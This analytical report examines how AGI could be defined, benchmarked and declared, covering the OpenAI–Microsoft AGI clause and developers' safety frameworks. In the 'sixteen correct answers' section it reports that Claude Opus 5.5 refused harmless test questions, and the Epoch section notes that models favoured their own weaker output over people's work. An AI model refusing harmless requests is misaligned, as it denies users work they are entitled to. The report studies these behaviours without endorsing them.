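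A definition also has to specify which tools the people in the comparison may use. Morris and colleagues point out that comparing a self-driving car with a driver who has no modern safety aids would be uninformative. But allowing modern tools causes a problem for AGI. If a human accountant may use the latest AI model, the standard rises with every new release, and a model can hardly outperform a person who is free to copy its answers. The definition therefore has to either limit people to the tools available on a set date or exclude their use of AI.

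### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a definition that someone could apply now. It defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. The list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists have built from more than a century of test results. It has ten domains worth 10 points each, and a system that scores all 100 points is AGI.

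| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Each domain divides its points among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has two points for deduction, four for induction, two for working out what other people know or believe, one for planning and one for adapting to unstated rules. GPT-5 missed two of the induction points and the one for adapting. The tests are often easy for people. To test long-term memory storage, for instance, a tester might ask the model to repeat a grocery list from an earlier conversation.

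Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks but leave the choice of test questions open, so anyone can grade a model by hand with the best tests available. This makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the questions, but two graders may score the same model differently.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the total can mislead. A system with 90 points and none for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) changes the averaging instead. Its formula raises each domain's score to a power p, averages the results and takes the p-th root. The lower p is, the more a weak domain pulls down the total. When p is 1, this is the ordinary average, and GPT-5 gets its 57 per cent. When p is 0.5, it gets 49 per cent. As p approaches 0, the formula becomes a geometric mean, and GPT-5's total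 falls to zero because one of its domain scores is zero.

Another dispute is whether workarounds should count. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortion" for covering for missing memory with a very long input, or for unreliable recall with a search engine. GPT-6 Astra can keep notes from one stretch of a long coding session to the next and search the earlier ones. This would probably count as another contortion by their reasoning, though a customer whose project gets finished may not care. Their definition is the best specified, but in August 2026 its website still gave official scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and none for any current model.

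Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish this definition of human-level AI from what they call economy-level AI. They reject profit as a measure, including the $100 billion figure that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly once used, because a narrow product like the iPhone can also earn billions.

| Choice | OpenAI's charter | Morris and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Economically valuable work | Mental tasks, including learning new skills | Ten domains of mental ability |
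| People | "Humans" | Adults with the relevant skill, by percentile | A well-educated adult |
| Consistency | Open | Open | Mostly open, though made-up facts cost points |
| Help | "Highly autonomous" | Separate scale for autonomy | Workarounds do not count as the missing ability |
| Share | "Most" | "Most", probably a very high percentage | All 100 points |

### Two readings of "most"

An example with invented figures shows how much depends on the word "most" in OpenAI's definition. Suppose desk work earns 50 per cent of all wages, client work 30 per cent and manual work 20 per cent. A model succeeds at 95 per cent of the desk tasks, 60 per cent of the client tasks and 10 per cent of the manual tasks.

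One way to score it is to weight each success rate by wages:

0.50 × 95% + 0.30 × 60% + 0.20 × 10% = 47.5% + 18% + 2% = 67.5%

The model succeeds at about two thirds of the work by value, so its developer announces AGI. An employer might object that a model that fails at four in ten client tasks can't be left to do client work. If the employer relies on a model only where it succeeds at least 80 per cent of the time, only desk work qualifies. Desk work is exactly half of all work by value, so by this standard the model falls short of doing most work.

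Other choices from the list also change the result. If manual work doesn't count, the model passes on both readings. If the model has to get a task right four times in a row, and its attempts are independent, its success rate falls from 95 to 81 per cent (0.95⁴) at desk work and from 60 to 13 per cent at client work.

| Rule, applied to the same invented model | Result | More than half? |
|---|---|---|
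| Success weighted by wages | 67.5% | Yes |
| Share of work in groups with at least 80% success | 50% | No |
| Success weighted by wages, without manual work | 81.9% | Yes |
| Share of work in groups with at least 80% success, without manual work | 62.5% | Yes |
| Success weighted by wages, four times in a row | 44.6% | No |

Wages also change, partly because of AI. If competition from the model halved total wages for desk work and left other wages unchanged, desk work would shrink to a third of the total. The model's weighted success would then drop from 67.5 to 58.3 per cent, although the model hadn't changed. A developer could miss its target because its model had pushed wages down. Wage weights should therefore come from a fixed year, preferably one before the model existed.

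### Near-perfect scores

Benchmarks, which are standardised tests, avoid some of these problems because their designers have already chosen the tasks and the scoring. Recent models have scored close to the maximum on several. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, and 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar games that players have to work out without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1 per cent and people scored 100 per cent, according to *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* (Harvey, 2026). Six months later, Greg Kamradt of the foundation said that Astra had beaten the human baseline for efficient play on 96 per cent of levels, effectively reaching human level on this test. This is a real and very fast advance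 in learning new tasks, which Morris and colleagues consider essential to AGI.

The size of the advance depends on how much help the model had. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with OpenAI's harness, the software that connects a model to a test and can manage its memory. It scored 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's harness, according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Nvidia had already used a harness to reach 100 per cent with Claude Opus 5, which scored about 30 per cent without the extra memory and tools. OpenAI states that its changes match real use more closely and do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3. Testing a product this way is reasonable, but a buyer who compares Astra's 99.9 per cent with another model's score on a plainer harness is partly comparing the harnesses.

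The human figure varies as well. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* (2026) puts the average human tester at 48 per cent, compared with the 100 per cent reported in March. Both figures can be right if each game was solved by some people but the typical tester solved far fewer games. On ARC Prize's own harness, Astra would then score above the average tester and well below people's combined best results.

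Games and mathematics problems are not a sample of paid work. The same launch page lists Astra's scores as 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam, 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench and 40.9 per cent on OpenAI's internal data science tasks. These results show that the near-perfect scores are not typical of everything OpenAI tested. They can't show how far Astra is from human level, because they are not percentages of a human's performance.

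OpenAI has a benchmark much closer to its own definition, GDPval, which covers tasks from many occupations. TechRepublic noticed that it was missing from the launch. In an early round, described in One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work*, experts compared answers from people and models without knowing which was which, and spent about an hour on each question. The human experts won narrowly. Even a clear win for AI would have covered only separate tasks, and a job also involves deciding which task to do next and fitting the results together.

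AI has done worse on other tests of job tasks. In July 2026, before Astra's release, The College Fix's *'Far from human level'* (2026) reported that popular models had scored below 25 per cent when researchers at the University of California, Berkeley tested them in more than 50 industries.

### Epoch's test on its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tried using its own staff's work as the test. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives three reasons: benchmark designers prefer tasks that are easy to grade, developers sometimes train models for the benchmark, and many benchmarks compare models with earlier models more than with people. Epoch gives models tasks that its staff do regularly, with the necessary context and tools, and grades the results by hand against the standard it expects of an employee.

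In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, say the tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The leaders, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, averaged 65 per cent.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published in November, reported on six models, including the two newest. None met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of many benchmarks. That gap is good evidence that benchmarks can miss differences that matter at work. On research tasks the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and overlook the most important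 findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

Claude Fable 5.2's results show the same problem as the invented example, since it earned about 82 per cent of the marks but passed none of the tasks. A developer that defined human level by average marks could call this close, but an employer who needed work fit to publish without corrections would still need the employee. Epoch's tasks come from a single research organisation, so its results are weak evidence about bookkeeping or insurance claims. But any large employer could repeat the method on its own work, and a few dozen such trials in different industries would show more directly than another mathematics score whether a model meets OpenAI's definition.

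### One correct answer or sixteen

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), a team at Google, tested consistency directly in *Humanity's First Exam*. They wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. Each of 18 models answered every question six times, without tools. The team then calculated how often a model would be right on a single try, and how often it would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row.

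| Model | Right on a single try | Right 16 times in a row |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Claude Opus 5.5 is less than 7 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try but 29 points behind on consistency. Part of the gap comes from Claude's refusals, which Kelly and colleagues count as failures because the questions are harmless. Without the refusals, its consistency would be 67.4 per cent.

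Across the models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the rest from questions that it sometimes got right. Anyone who deploys a model can catch occasional errors by retrying and comparing answers, but this won't help if the model miscounts the mugs the same way every time.

Kelly and colleagues also tested people, who got 90.8 per cent of the original questions right. The best models scored higher on a single try, even though the team had already dropped any question that two or more of its four human testers missed. Several models are therefore already above the typical person in average accuracy on questions chosen to expose AI's mistakes.

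Nobody knows whether the models are more consistent than people, because no person answered the same question more than once. If people slipped at random on 9 per cent of questions, they would get 16 in a row right only about a fifth of the time. That estimate is probably too low, since the same calculation predicts 70 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra, which actually achieved 92.4 per cent. But anyone whose definition requires near-perfect consistency from a machine should first establish how consistent people are.

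The mix of questions matters as much as the scoring, because an examiner could put either people or models ahead by changing the proportions. People did worst on mathematical and rule-following questions and best on visual ones, while the models did the reverse. Errors of visual perception made up 73 per cent of the models' wrong answers. Exam scores also don't measure what share of ordinary tasks a model fails, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in their trials had got wrong.

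### Do critics keep raising the bar?

When Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, posted "AGI has arrived" after Astra's launch, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester, a consultancy, accuses critics like Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, but in this dispute he relied on ten requirements from a bet, several of which Forrester considers closer to superintelligence. ARC-AGI-3 also illustrates this complaint. In March, AI's failure on the test was proof that it could not do something people find easy. If that failure counted against AGI, success on the test in September should count as evidence for it.

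Passing a test should count as evidence, but only about the ability that the test measures. A test is a proxy for something broader, so when models pass it and still fail at ordinary tasks, it makes sense to find a better test. Whether the new test sets a higher standard depends on how well people do on it. Half of the questions in *Humanity's First Exam* took people about a minute or less, and a typical person gets nine in ten right, so the standard is still an ordinary adult. Critics who set a requirement that hardly any adult could meet are using a different standard, and they should admit that they are no longer testing for human-level ability.

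The complaint is stronger against an endless search for failures. Morris and colleagues hold that finding tasks that people can typically do and a system can't is enough to show that the system is not AGI at a given level. Someone who looks hard enough may always find another such task. Morris and colleagues accept that the remaining failures will at some point be too unusual to matter in practice, but they don't specify that point, and critics and developers will disagree widely about where it is.

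Those who announce AGI can also choose a definition that is easy to meet. Forrester published its criteria in August 2025, a year before Astra, so it could not have fitted them to the result. But its first stage, "competent AGI", covers software that works within a specific domain under close supervision. Such software would fail OpenAI's definition on both autonomy and breadth.

Borrowing a standard from psychology helps somewhat because, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes, psychologists did not develop their theory of human abilities to judge AI. But people still have to adapt the tests to machines, weight the domains and decide what counts as a pass, and the paper says they should disclose those choices.

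A developer could make the argument much less heated by publishing its choices before it trains the model: how it will sample the tasks, which people it will compare the model with and what tools they may use, how many times in a row the model must succeed, what help the model may have, and what share of the work it must be able to do. Critics who thought the standard too low would have to object before anyone knew the model's score.

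## Deciding who may declare that the target has been reached

Even if a developer publishes its definition of AGI in advance, somebody still has to apply it and announce the result. Anybody can say that AGI has arrived, and some executives have said so more than once. The only binding arrangement known to have depended on whether it had arrived was a clause in the contracts between OpenAI and Microsoft. The clause lasted from 2019 to April 2026. Before dropping it, the two companies changed the test for AGI, who would decide whether the test had been met, and what would happen if it had.

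### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became the preferred partner for selling OpenAI's technology. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement, which offered Microsoft licences only to "pre-AGI technologies". If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft's commercial rights would lapse. OpenAI had insisted on this limit, according to The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*. OpenAI was founded as a nonprofit to build something its founders thought could bring a golden age or human extinction, and the limit let a commercial partner profit from the earlier products without gaining rights to AGI.

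The contract stayed private until it became an exhibit in Elon Musk's 2026 court case against OpenAI. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* reports that the contract used the definition in OpenAI's charter almost word for word, including "most economically valuable work". OpenAI alone decided whether it had met that definition, which was loose enough to support a claim that it had. *OpenAI has an AGI problem* points out that both companies had obvious reasons to influence the timing. OpenAI would regain control of its intellectual property by announcing AGI early, so Microsoft had reason to slow the process down.

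In 2023 the companies added a financial test. The Information reported in 2024 that they would treat AGI as achieved only once OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. The Decoder describes this test as an addition to the charter's definition, so a system had to meet both.

The new test suited Microsoft. OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, and a source told The Information that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI. On those terms, an early declaration could hardly have hurt Microsoft. In 2023 the columnist Matt Levine had joked about OpenAI building a superintelligence, paying its investors their capped returns and saying goodbye. Under the profit test, OpenAI would at least have needed a system that could earn enough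 to pay those returns.

Profit is a poor measure of ability, because a system could do most of the world's work and still earn little if competitors sold the same thing at cost. The required profit could also have changed for reasons unrelated to AI. California Insider reports that a Microsoft board memo of January 2023 set a target return of $92 billion on a $13 billion investment, to rise with inflation and by a further 20 per cent a year from 2025. Four such increases would take $92 billion to about $191 billion before inflation (92 × 1.2⁴). If the profit required for AGI rose with the investors' entitlement, the same models would have had to earn about twice as much to count as AGI.

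#### The expert panel of October 2025

OpenAI lost its sole right to decide when it restructured its business. It needed Microsoft's consent, and stood to lose as much as $10 billion in funding if it did not finish by the end of 2025. In the agreement that OpenAI (2025) announced that October, OpenAI would still make the declaration, but an "independent expert panel" would then have to verify it. Several things depended on the outcome:

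- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and its position as the only cloud provider for OpenAI's programming interface, would last until AGI.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.
- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, though it would spread the payments over a longer period.

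Microsoft's rights to models and products no longer depended on the answer. They ran through 2032 and included models built after AGI.

Under the announcement, OpenAI would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel confirmed that the target had been reached. This gave the two companies their clearest reason to disagree about when that happened. The share was 20 per cent, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*.

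Other terms created the opposite incentives. Microsoft now held about 27 per cent of OpenAI, a stake worth roughly $135 billion, so it would gain about $13.5 billion if a favourable verdict raised OpenAI's value by a tenth. And if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to build its own AGI, it had to stay below a limit on computing power until OpenAI declared AGI. Lifting that limit would have helped a competitor, so OpenAI had a reason to wait.

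The companies' chief executives had both dismissed the concept they were building into the contract. Sam Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" that August, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella had said earlier in the year that claiming an AGI milestone for oneself was "nonsensical benchmark hacking", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless*. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* notes that the two men had no common definition of AGI or timeline for it in a joint podcast about the deal.

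#### The end of the clause

On February 27, 2026, when OpenAI announced a large investment from Amazon, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been reached were unchanged. Everyone's interests were therefore the same as in October. Outsiders learned only that the clause was still in force, since the companies had not published the definition.

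Amazon's investment may have created a second trigger. Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relayed a report that $35 billion of the money could depend on OpenAI reaching an AGI milestone or selling shares to the public. GeekWire examined the filings and found a milestone that would oblige Amazon to pay within five business days, but the companies had blacked out its definition. Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was not making "new deals that stop when AGI gets reached", which GeekWire took as a sign that the milestone is something else. GeekWire is probably right, but Altman's answer does not quite rule out AGI, because the milestone would start a payment rather than stop a deal. If the milestone is AGI, OpenAI has a $35 billion incentive for it to be declared reached before the commitment expires at the end of 2028.

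Two months later the companies removed AGI from their contract. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) published on April 27, the company will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 but loses exclusivity, and OpenAI can sell through any cloud provider. Willison read the phrase about technology progress as the end of the AGI clause, and The Verge reached the same conclusion.

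Nobody now has to decide whether OpenAI has achieved AGI for the purposes of this contract. Both companies got much of what they had wanted from the clause. OpenAI escaped exclusivity and capped its payments without having to prove it had achieved AGI, and Microsoft gained an income and a licence that an announcement of AGI could not end early. The original purpose of the limit was lost, because Microsoft can use any model OpenAI builds before the end of 2032, however capable.

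### The announcement of September 2026

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, a little over four months after the clause ended. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters "I think we're there" but left readers to decide for themselves. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* presents this as his personal belief. Forlini's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (2026) reports a more cautious version. In it, Brockman thought it "reasonable" to call Astra the first AGI and said that AGI had come in bits and pieces, not in the one big moment he had once predicted.

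Siegler writes that when a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger. Six months earlier the question would have been much harder to answer, because a formal yes would have sent the claim to the panel and Microsoft's lawyers would have examined it closely. By September 2026 Brockman could say what he liked about AGI with few consequences, which is a good reason to give his remark little weight.

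Altman had played down the term AGI two days earlier, in an interview that Sources' *Trailer* had advertised for September 1. Information Age quotes him calling it an "irrelevant marketing term" and saying that declaring it achieved would have no significance, although he also thought AGI was "sort of" here, or at least close. He and OpenAI's president thus roughly agreed about the technology, but only the president thought the label worth announcing.

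No outside body had checked the claim. US officials had looked at Astra before its release, but the arrangement was voluntary and gave them no power to approve or refuse the release.

The best-known endorsement came from Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who posted on September 6 that AGI had arrived. Roytburg (2026) reports in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that Huang said OpenAI had trained Astra on 100,000 of Nvidia's chips, after deleting a post that put the number at 300,000. By Roytburg's count, Huang had declared AGI twice before. One of those declarations came on a podcast in March, when the host, Lex Fridman, asked how soon AI could start a technology company and build it to a value of $1 billion. Huang said it already could, then added that Fridman had not said the company must stay that valuable "forever" (Fortune, 2026). Fridman's test is much narrower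 than most definitions of AGI, and Huang did not mention it in September.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called Huang's post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat" (quoted by Forrester) and asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. Huang did, because Nvidia sells chips to OpenAI and had agreed to invest $30 billion in the company.

In a tentative first reaction, reproduced in gleem's *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus thought Astra was a genuine advance but expected it to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He also complained that enthusiasts had received an early look at the model while sceptics had not.

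Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, also doubted the claim. He told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra could not. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, thought the public evidence could not establish AGI because no definition or measure was stable enough to judge it against. The ARC Prize Foundation, whose test Brockman had cited, said that Astra represented meaningful progress but that it was not claiming Astra was AGI.

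Almost everyone who took a side had something to gain. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* suggests reading Brockman's phrase with that sale in mind. Forrester, which agreed that AGI had arrived, ended its announcement by inviting clients to book a planning session about it. Marcus had a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, on whether AI would manage ten difficult tasks by the end of 2027. Readers had no disinterested verdict to compare these claims with, although the interests do not show that anybody was wrong.

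### What a credible verifier would need

To settle the matter, a body would have needed criteria that everyone could read before the test. Johnson's objection applies to experts as much as to executives, since professors with no agreed definition will reach different conclusions. Publishing the criteria also stops a developer from choosing which results to show. TechRepublic noticed that OpenAI left GDPval, its own test of paid work, out of Astra's launch. A verifier committed to that test would have had to report the score.

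The panel's members must have no stake in the verdict. Shares are the most obvious conflict of interest, but consulting work, research grants and public bets can also create one. The parties to a contract could choose a panel as in commercial arbitration, where each side names a member and those two choose a third. This method would be too narrow if the verdict affected people outside the contract. *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), an Oxford white paper about a different body, suggests combining a council of 40 member states with a committee of experts to provide both political legitimacy and scientific rigour. A similar division could work for AGI, with a representative body approving the definition and experts only applying it.

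Verifiers also need more access to the model than a few days with a public chat window, because a score can depend heavily on the software around the model, as Astra's did on ARC-AGI-3. The panel would need to test the model with and without the developer's software, choose its own tasks, see failed runs as well as successful ones, and find out whether the developer had trained the model on similar questions. If the company used the system only internally, the panel would have to work inside the company.

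Everyone should know beforehand what will happen if the panel declares that the target has been reached, because the consequences determine how sure the panel needs to be. A wrong verdict would do little harm if it affected only a company's press release. If billions of dollars depended on it, the panel would need stronger evidence and better protection from people who wanted a particular answer.

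Finally, there must be a way to challenge the result, and to challenge a developer that says nothing. In a 2024 complaint, which HackerNoon reproduced, Musk alleged that OpenAI had already reached the AGI threshold and was keeping the technology for private gain. The complaint cited Microsoft researchers who had called GPT-4 an early and still incomplete version of AGI. The word "incomplete" somewhat weakens that evidence, but Musk had nowhere except a court to raise the claim. The 2026 trial did not settle whether OpenAI had reached AGI. The Information reported that AGI came up constantly but that nobody argued about it directly, and the judge told jurors that "this isn't a technical case".

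The panel that OpenAI and Microsoft announced in 2025 met one of the five requirements:

| Requirement | The 2025 panel |
|---|---|
| Published criteria | Not met. The companies published neither a definition nor a test. |
| Members without a stake | Not shown. The companies called the panel independent but did not name its members or say how they would choose them. |
| Access to the model | Not shown. The announced terms gave the panel no right to test anything. |
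| Stated consequence | Met. The companies said which rights and payments would end. |
| Appeal | Not met. They announced no way to contest a verdict, and the panel could act only after OpenAI had declared AGI. |

The private contract may have filled some of these gaps. *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement* treats the missing details as open questions. Two companies can settle a dispute between themselves under secret rules, but outsiders would have had little reason to accept the panel's verdict.

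### Whether anyone needs to declare it

The simplest argument against an official declaration is that the two companies with the most at stake in one decided they didn't need it. They replaced an event that nobody could define with two dates and a sum of money, which an accountant can check. A clause that depends on one disputed word also gives each side a reason to put its effort into arguing about what the word means.

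AGI may not arrive on a specific date that anyone could declare. OpenAI wrote in March 2025 that it now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and Brockman's phrase "bits and pieces" fits that view. Walsh doubts that there will ever be a single test, because general intelligence covers too much. Anyone issuing an official verdict would have to draw a line somewhere in the series, and the models just before and after it might be nearly identical.

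Important decisions also went ahead without a declaration that AGI had been reached. OpenAI restricted Astra's hacking abilities because the model had reached the company's critical cybersecurity threshold, and it would have had the same reason to do so even if everyone had agreed that Astra was not AGI.

Economic effects might even make a panel unnecessary. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that investors who expected AGI would push up real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates by roughly one percentage point for each extra point of growth they foresaw. If AI were about to add five or ten points to growth, the rise would be hard to miss. Real rates have risen by three to four points since 2021, which Halperin attributes partly to spending on data centres. But Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi of MIT found that yields on long-term US government bonds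 tended to fall around major model releases, by a little over 0.1 points on average. Halperin thinks this suggests investors were disappointed.

Share prices are harder to interpret. On the first trading day after Huang's post, the cloud company CoreWeave rose 15 per cent while Nvidia fell 2 per cent. Interest rates are better evidence, but they reflect expected growth rather than what a model can do. If a model could do most people's jobs but the law kept it out of hospitals, schools and courts, rates might barely move.

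These arguments are convincing against an official ruling on the word "AGI" but less so against outside checks, because customers and investors still need to know whether a model can do what its developer says it can. An outside evaluator can report that a model completed 70 per cent of a published list of tasks to a professional standard without deciding whether to call it AGI.

The 2019 clause was also meant to keep an extraordinarily powerful system from passing automatically to a commercial partner, and a fixed date can't do that. Microsoft's licence now runs through 2032 whether OpenAI's models improve slightly or learn to do all of OpenAI's research by themselves. Companies that wanted the old protection back would need a trigger that depends on ability, but it could be much narrower than AGI. For example, they could reopen the licence if a model ran OpenAI's research for three months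 without human direction, and let outside examiners inspect the records.

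## Applying a developer's own danger thresholds

Frontier developers already use triggers that are narrower than AGI and depend on what a model can do. They write these triggers into their own safety frameworks, test their own models against them, and decide for themselves what to do if a model reaches one. OpenAI's most serious thresholds remained hypothetical until August 2026, when the company found that it could not rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the highest level of hacking ability in its framework.

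### From a kind of harm to a safeguard

A safety framework links a harm that has not happened yet to a test that somebody can run now. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes the link in five steps:

1. OpenAI chooses a kind of harm. It considers only severe harm, which it defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks an ability closely if there is a plausible route from the ability to such a harm and testers can measure the ability. The harm must also be immediate or irreparable, and people must have been unable to cause it with earlier tools, such as those of 2021. Three areas qualify: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself.
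2. It describes the route. In biology, one worry is a person with basic technical training who wants to make a known biological weapon but lacks the expertise.
3. It sets the level of ability that would open the route. A model reaches the High level in biology if it gives that person meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 could offer. It reaches the Critical level if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.
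4. It tests the model. Testers use a version that almost never refuses, with the best available software around it, and treat the result as a minimum, because users may later find ways to get more out of the model. Automated tests come first, with warning scores that OpenAI fixes in advance. Experts or outside laboratories may then look more closely.
5. It ties safeguards to the result. At High, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases the model. At Critical, it must have them during development too, whether or not it plans a release.

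Fixing the comparison at 2021 ensures that the combined effect of successive models counts. If OpenAI instead compared each model with what people could already do using last year's models, every release would add only a little, and the combined increase could pass the threshold without any single model crossing it.

The last step, judging the safeguards, is the vaguest. Testers can at least try to find out whether a model helps a novice, but OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the standard for High models "super vague" and says it is very unclear how much assurance would be enough. OpenAI lists possible safeguards and ways to test them, but only as examples.

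### The Seoul commitments

Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company could reduce it adequately. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below its threshold.

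This required little new work from OpenAI, whose progress report for the Paris summit pointed to the framework it had published in 2023 (OpenAI, 2025). Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025, so several of the twenty signatories probably had no framework by the deadline. More companies may well have one by now, because California and the European Union now require it of large developers.

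*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, compares developers' published policies. The common elements include commitments to halt development if a worrying ability emerges before the company can put the right protections in place, though the wording varies a great deal.

### Who decides, and whether anyone has to stop

| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, February 2026 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
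|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate, on an internal group's advice; the board can reverse the decision | The chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" | Internal governance councils |
| What a crossing requires | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical | Safeguards that Anthropic sets for itself, and public reports on the remaining risk | An approved safety case before release, and before some large internal uses |
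| Whether it promises to stop | Yes, until it has specified safeguards for the Critical level | Only in some circumstances, chiefly when it leads its rivals | Clearer about holding back a release than about halting development |

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind's own councils judge whether the argument succeeds, and the other two companies also make the final decision internally.

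At OpenAI, the internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can make decisions without the group. OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster". A committee of the board can review the leadership's decisions, but the leadership doesn't have to wait for that review.

OpenAI's promise to stop is the plainest of the three, but it requires OpenAI to halt development only until it has specified the safeguards a Critical model needs. OpenAI therefore controls how long the halt lasts. After that, it must still have adequate safeguards during development, but it also judges whether they are adequate.

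OpenAI also allows itself to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. The reasoning is that one company's caution achieves little when the same danger is available elsewhere. Anthropic took this reasoning much further in 2026.

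### Anthropic's change of promise

In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, Anthropic sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, modeled on laboratory biosafety levels. A model that crossed a capability threshold needed the next level of safeguards. If Anthropic couldn't provide them or an adequate temporary substitute, it would have to restrict the model. If the missing safeguard was security against theft, it would also have to pause the training of models at least as capable.

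Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Many of the most demanding safeguards are now recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic had previously promised to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind. It now promises to delay development mainly when it has a significant lead and the risk of catastrophe is also significant. It also added a public roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports, some of which outsiders will review.

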